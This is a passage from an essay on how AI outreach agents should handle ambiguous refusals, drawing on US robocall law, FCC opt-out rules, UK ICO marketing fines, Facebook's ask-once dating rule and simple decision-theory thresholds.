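Replacing the second pitch with a clarifying question wouldn't reduce the legal exposure much. Asking "Would you like to hear from us again?" in a synthetic voice still makes it an artificial-voice call, and without consent it can cost the same $500 in damages, even if the question annoys a firm refuser less than another pitch would.

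Some judges worry that these sums are out of proportion to the harm. In *Van Elzen v. American Home Shield*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin quotes a warning about "monstrous aggregate awards" built from small violations by machines and AI. It also quotes an earlier judge's remark that the threat of bankruptcy can force companies to settle before anyone has established liability. The worry is reasonable when a call that took ten seconds to ignore leads to a $500 award. But an award that matched the actual annoyance would be too small for anyone to claim, so companies could disregard it.

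### Unwelcome but lawful

The researcher who meant her no as final would probably have no claim in the United States if the organiser's agent emailed her again, because she never asked it to stop and an invitation to speak isn't a sales pitch. If it telephoned her office instead, the national Do Not Call registry wouldn't protect her, because it doesn't cover business numbers. The line between business and personal numbers isn't always clear, and Hernández held that the status of a mobile phone used for both can be a question for a jury. In Britain, one polite follow-up is far too mild to be harassment. She could object under data protection law, but that would mainly protect her from messages after the follow-up.

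Lawmakers have good reasons not to penalise every unwelcome email. Job seekers, charities and neighbours sometimes write again after a vague answer, and few people would want courts to rule on these exchanges. But a sender that counts only its legal cost in *H* will follow up on almost every ambiguous refusal it receives by email, because that cost is close to zero.

The legal thresholds are also based on persistence by one sender, so a researcher who gets one polite follow-up from each of many unrelated organisations has nobody to sue.

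## Written rules for unclear refusals: one follow-up, one question or a final no

Because the law permits most email follow-ups to a vague refusal, senders have to set their own limits. Survey researchers, regulators and at least one large employer have written rules for unclear answers. These rules differ most in who has to send the next clear message. A researcher who was only busy has to get back in touch if an unclear answer counts as a no, while one who meant no has to refuse again if it doesn't. A clarifying question can spare her the second refusal, but only if ignoring it counts as a no.

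### One follow-up

Survey researchers come closest to a rule of one polite follow-up. The American Association for Public Opinion Research task force accepts a second approach after a soft refusal but advises against repeatedly trying to persuade the same person.

American telephone rules let banks alert customers to suspected fraud, data breaches and pending money transfers without getting consent first, but allow only three alerts per event over three days, according to National Law Review's *FCC Adopts Overhaul of TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2026). If the customer opts out, the bank has to stop at once. These alerts mainly benefit the customer, and the FCC has declined to extend the exemption to other businesses or kinds of message.

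The bank sends its second and third messages to customers who don't reply. Someone who hasn't reacted to a warning about a strange payment may not have seen it, so another message could save them money. An organiser could copy this by sending one reminder to people who don't answer and none to people who ask him to stop.

By replying "Hectic this quarter", the researcher has shown that she saw the invitation, but she hasn't asked for the messages to end. If the organiser's only instruction to his agent is to send each person at most two messages, the agent may send her the reminder meant for people who didn't reply. She would reasonably conclude that nobody had read her answer. A better rule would cancel all planned reminders to a person as soon as they reply, and state separately whether an unclear refusal allows another message.

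The rule also has to specify what period it covers and whose messages count. "One follow-up" could mean one ever or one for each year's conference, which adds up to ten over a decade. If the limit applies to each agent instead of each user, adding agents raises the total number of messages allowed. Jeff Sebo could have received his forty emails from iLands agents even if every agent had obeyed a limit of one message.

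A cap of one follow-up limits the damage from a bad estimate of *p*, the probability that a refusal is soft, but it doesn't make that follow-up worthwhile. In the decision-theory section's main example, a single follow-up does more harm than good when *p* is 0.5.

### One question: the American clarifying text

Suppose a bank customer has agreed to receive fraud alerts, payment reminders and declined-card notices by text, and she replies "stop" to a payment reminder. The bank can't tell whether she also wants to stop the fraud alerts. Capital One, an American bank, asked the FCC to let senders check what the customer meant.

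The FCC's *Strengthening the Ability of Consumers To Stop Robocalls* (2024) lets a sender reply to a request to stop with a single text confirming it. If the customer had consented to several kinds of message, the text may also ask whether the request covers all of them. The sender can't use the text to advertise or to try to change the customer's mind. If the sender replies within five minutes, the FCC presumes that the customer's earlier consent covers the reply. After that, the sender has to show that the delay was reasonable.

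If the customer doesn't answer, the sender must stop all automated calls and texts that need her consent. If she answers "stop" again, the sender can't ask another question. Consumer groups supported Capital One's request on condition that silence would end all the messages.

The FCC had already let senders confirm an opt-out with one text, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FCC Ruling Allows “One-Time Opt-Out Confirmation Messages” to Continue*. The FCC reasoned that a confirmation helps ensure that someone who appears to have opted out meant to.

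These conditions limit the harm that asking can do. A question sent within minutes reaches the customer while she is still thinking about the messages, and if she ignores it, the messages stop. She also has a good reason to answer, because she might otherwise lose warnings about her own money. A researcher asked by a conference she has never heard of has less reason to answer, so a smaller share of soft refusers would probably say yes in that case.

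The sender may ask what "stop" covers, but not whether the customer meant it. The scope of the researcher's reply is similarly unclear, because "hectic this quarter" turns down this year's event without giving a definite answer about the next. But the bank's customer had agreed to receive texts, while the researcher never agreed to anything. The FCC's rule can therefore help an organiser word a question, but it is a weaker guide to whether he may send one.

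Some lawyers, writing in the National Law Review, advise a retailer that receives a reply such as "Please cease!" to send a short message asking the customer to clarify, and to treat silence as an opt-out. This seems to go beyond what the FCC intended, since "Please cease!" is unclear only to software that searches for set words. An agent built on a language model can understand it and should stop messaging the customer.

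### What changes in November 2026

The clarifying text has been lawful since 4 April 2024, but that permission will probably end soon. On 30 September 2026, the FCC adopted new rules that take effect on 25 November. The draft it published three weeks earlier, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), kept the confirmation text but dropped the sentence that allows a request for clarification. According to National Law Review's *FCC Adopts TCPA Opt-Out Changes for Retailers and Consumer Brands* (2026), the final version largely follows the draft. The FCC is also inviting comments on whether to let senders ask which messages a customer meant to stop, which suggests the new rules don't allow it.

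The new rules set default interpretations for most unclear opt-outs. If a customer opts out of an informational message, meaning one without advertising, the company may assume she has refused only that category of message. If she opts out of an advertisement, she has refused all automated advertising from that company. The 2024 order would have applied a single opt-out to every kind of message that needed consent, but the FCC repeatedly delayed that part and has now replaced it.

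The main reason for the change was the harm from stopping messages that customers still wanted. A customer who lost her fraud alerts by rejecting payment reminders might find out only after a theft. The FCC draft mentions a survey, cited by the American Bankers Association, in which 62% of respondents worried that a broad opt-out would make their bank stop all its messages. Banks have an interest in that finding, but consumer groups also supported narrowing the rule. But people who want everything to stop may have to opt out several times, a burden the FCC considers minimal.

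Another open question in the draft is whether silence should still count as a refusal of everything. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents American electricity companies, had argued that this may be a broader refusal than customers intend. The objection is reasonable when someone could miss a warning about a power cut, but weaker for a conference invitation, because the researcher loses only one chance to speak.

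Companies will also be able to decide how people must refuse. They may choose a keypad option, seven standard words such as "stop" and "unsubscribe", or a website or telephone number. They may disregard refusals that arrive any other way, provided each call or text clearly discloses the chosen method. The reasonable-person test for text replies applies until November. After that, a customer who writes "please leave me alone" to a company that has chosen the standard words may not have validly withdrawn her consent. Companies will still have separate do-not-call duties for sales calls.

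Companies wanted this partly because some customers seem to avoid the word "stop" on purpose. Mondaq's *One Text To Rule Them All (Maybe)* (2026) describes "opt-out evaders", who reply in words that an automated system will miss and then sue when the texts continue. In one Californian case, the man suing had apparently left his actual opt-out message out of his claim to avoid dismissal, so the court invited the company to consider seeking sanctions.

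Such lawsuits are a good reason to want fixed words, but the rule will also affect people who didn't notice the instructions. Companies also told the FCC that they often have to process unusual replies by hand, which causes delay and expense. A company whose agent already reads every reply can't use that excuse. If the agent understands "please leave me alone" and keeps texting because the customer didn't type "stop", it is knowingly ignoring a refusal, even if the law allows it.

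### When the question itself breaks the law

British regulators have fined companies for asking people about their marketing preferences. In August 2016, the airline Flybe sent more than 3.3 million emails headed "Are your details correct?" to people who had told it they didn't want marketing, according to Wired-Gov's *ICO warns UK firms to respect customers’ data wishes* (2017). The email asked them to correct out-of-date information and update their preferences, and said those who did might be entered into a prize draw.

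The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection and electronic marketing law, fined Flybe £70,000 in March 2017. The ICO reasoned that an email asking people whether they want to change their marketing preferences is itself marketing (Osborne Clarke, *Flybe*, 2017).

Flybe had nothing to clarify, because its recipients had already given a clear no. Honda's case is harder. RPC's *ICO issues fines for emails seeking consent to marketing* (2017) reports that the carmaker emailed 289,790 customers under the heading "would you like to hear from Honda?" They had given some sign of agreeing to marketing, but Honda had no record of their specific preferences. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Flybe and Honda fined for not respecting marketing opt-outs*, Honda blamed a flaw in its dealers' software, which had sometimes left the preference field incomplete or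 entered an X instead of a yes or no.

The ICO fined Honda £13,000 for emails whose heading was almost exactly what an outreach agent might ask. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that Honda couldn't show it had consent to send them. According to Lewis Silkin's *ICO fines Flybe and Honda*, Honda called the message a "service email" that helped it comply with data protection law, but the ICO considered it clearly direct marketing.

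The decision is easier to defend because Honda, not its customers, caused the uncertainty. Honda had failed to record what they wanted, then asked all of them to fix its records. It could have waited until each customer next visited a dealer, though it would have lost some willing customers in the meantime. An agent can create the same problem by losing a recipient's reply from its memory. It should then search for the original email or ask its user, rather than ask the recipient to answer again.

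A company can still be fined if it puts the question inside another email. The ICO later fined Moneysupermarket, a price-comparison site, over an email with a section that reminded customers they had opted out of marketing and gave them a large link in case they wanted to reconsider. Osborne Clarke concludes that companies will find it very difficult to encourage people to change their preferences, even in a message that also has another purpose.

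The fines were small per email. Flybe paid about 2.1 pence and Honda about 4.5 pence, although Flybe had deliberately emailed people who had refused. A company that expected to earn more than a few pence per email might decide the risk was worth taking.

A single complaint appears to have led to Honda's fine, according to Lewis Silkin, although more than 280,000 people received the email. This is another reason not to measure annoyance by counting complaints.

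### Writing an acceptable question

The American conditions and the British fines together suggest when an outreach agent may reasonably ask a recipient to clarify an unclear refusal. The agent needs a lawful basis for writing to her at all, and her own words must leave open whether it may contact her again. It should ask soon after she replies, in the same conversation, because a question sent three months later is more like a new approach. It shouldn't offer a reward or repeat the invitation. If she doesn't answer, or answers unclearly again, it should stop contacting her.

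A suitable question to the researcher might read: "Thank you for letting me know. Would you like an invitation to next year's conference? If you don't reply, I won't write again."

The first sentence accepts her refusal of this year's event. The second is a question about one specific invitation, so the organiser can't treat a yes as permission to send a newsletter. The third lets her refuse by doing nothing. The message doesn't mention the fee, the other speakers or how much the organiser admires her work, because these would be attempts to persuade her.

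The agent should put her on the do-not-contact list before it sends the question, and take her off only if she says yes. If it then loses its record of the exchange, as agents lost instructions in the experiments on compaction, the worst result is that it wrongly stops contacting her. If it waited to see whether she answered before adding her, the same loss could lead it to send her another invitation.

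Even this message could be unlawful in Britain if the organiser needed consent and didn't have it. He can avoid much of the problem, and the extra message, by including this line in the original invitation: "If the timing doesn't suit you but you'd like us to ask again next year, please say so."

Suppose that 70% of soft refusers and 5% of firm refusers respond to that sentence by asking for another invitation (both figures are invented). If the agent starts with *p* at 0.5, such a request raises it to 70/75, or about 0.93, and the agent should follow up. A refusal without such a request lowers *p* to 30/125, or 0.24, and the agent should stop. In the main example, asking is best when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.9, so the agent doesn't need to ask in either case. The organiser could still lose soft refusers who skimmed the invitation and missed the sentence.

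### A final no: asking a colleague out once

Facebook employees could ask a colleague out only once, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in the World Economic Forum's *Asking out a coworker on a date is okay. But only once* (2018). If the colleague turned them down, they couldn't ask again. Heidi Swartz, Facebook's global head of employment law, said ambiguous answers such as "I'm busy" or "I can't that night" counted as a no.

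The *Journal* reported that Google had the same rule, but a Google spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company had no formal limit on how often an employee could ask. Google's written policy dealt with conflicts of interest, and the company discouraged relationships between employees who seemed to have unequal power. In the Daily Dot, Valens describes Facebook's rule as an attempt to combat harassment.

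Facebook's rule takes the decision about what an unclear answer means away from the person who asked, who is the most likely to get it wrong. Bohns and DeVincent found that people who make romantic advances underestimate how uncomfortable it is to reject them, and a hopeful colleague can easily hear "I can't that night" as a hint to suggest another night.

The rule will sometimes prevent a date that both people wanted. The World Economic Forum cites a survey in which up to 41% of workers had dated a colleague, and nearly a third of those relationships led to marriage, so stopping by mistake can mean a serious loss. The survey doesn't show how many of these couples began with an unclear refusal. The rule as reported doesn't stop someone who really was busy from suggesting another evening herself, though she may be too shy to.

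Facebook would have had trouble measuring whether the rule worked, because it could count only the violations that someone reported. Dates that never happened leave no record, and complaints might have risen because employees had learned that a second request was against the rules.

Gizmodo also notes that it can be unclear what counts as asking. An employee could suggest coffee one week and a concert the next, then claim never to have asked anyone on a date. An outreach agent could get around a final no in the same way, by following a declined conference invitation with a request for a podcast interview. The FCC's rule for advertising is broader. According to National Law Review, if a customer opts out of a sale announcement, the retailer can't switch her to promotions for a different product. A final-no rule for an agent should likewise cover new requests from the same user, unless the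 recipient has said she would welcome them.

### Why some institutions allow more persistence

The UK press code requires journalists to stop pursuing someone who asks them to stop. Someone who tells a reporter "this isn't a good time" may therefore get another call unless they ask the reporter to stop. The table shows how each approach would probably treat "things are hectic this quarter".

| Approach | Effect of the reply | Who has to speak up |
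|---|---|---|
| Facebook's ask-once rule | Contact ends | Someone who was only busy |
| One question, with silence as a no | The sender may ask once | Someone who was only busy, by answering yes |
| Survey task force's codes for soft refusals | The organisation may try again | Someone who meant no |
| UK press code | The reporter may try again | Someone who meant no |
| FCC's standard opt-out words | Messages may continue | Someone who meant no, using the right word |

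Repeated encounters explain part of the difference. Colleagues often see each other every week, so a person who was only busy has many chances to bring up the invitation. If 80% of soft refusers would do so, the average loss from a wrong stop falls from 50 units to 10. With the other numbers from the main example unchanged, the sender should stop whenever *p* is below about 0.77, rather than 0.4. A second unwanted request also does more harm between colleagues, because the person who refused can't avoid the person who asked.

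Unequal power is another reason for caution. Someone who refuses her manager may worry about her job, so even a short question can put pressure on her. If the harm of asking a firm refuser rises from 20 units to 60, asking makes sense only when *p* is above about 0.91.

High stakes can justify more persistence. Suppose a reporter wants to question a minister about missing public money, and the loss from wrongly stopping is 2,000 units because the public would never get an answer. With the original harms, the reporter should try again whenever *p* is above about 0.18. The minister has staff to take calls and can easily tell the reporter to stop. The same rule protects a bereaved parent less well, because she may never have dealt with a reporter and may not know that she has to ask him to stop.

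Outreach agents may work for people in any of these positions. An agent writing for a research funder, which has power over the researchers it contacts, should follow a rule closer to Facebook's. A reporter's agent may have good reason to contact a minister again after "this isn't a good time". The conference organiser has little power over the researcher and no public interest to justify pressing her. She has his email address, so if she was only busy, she can tell him when she is free.
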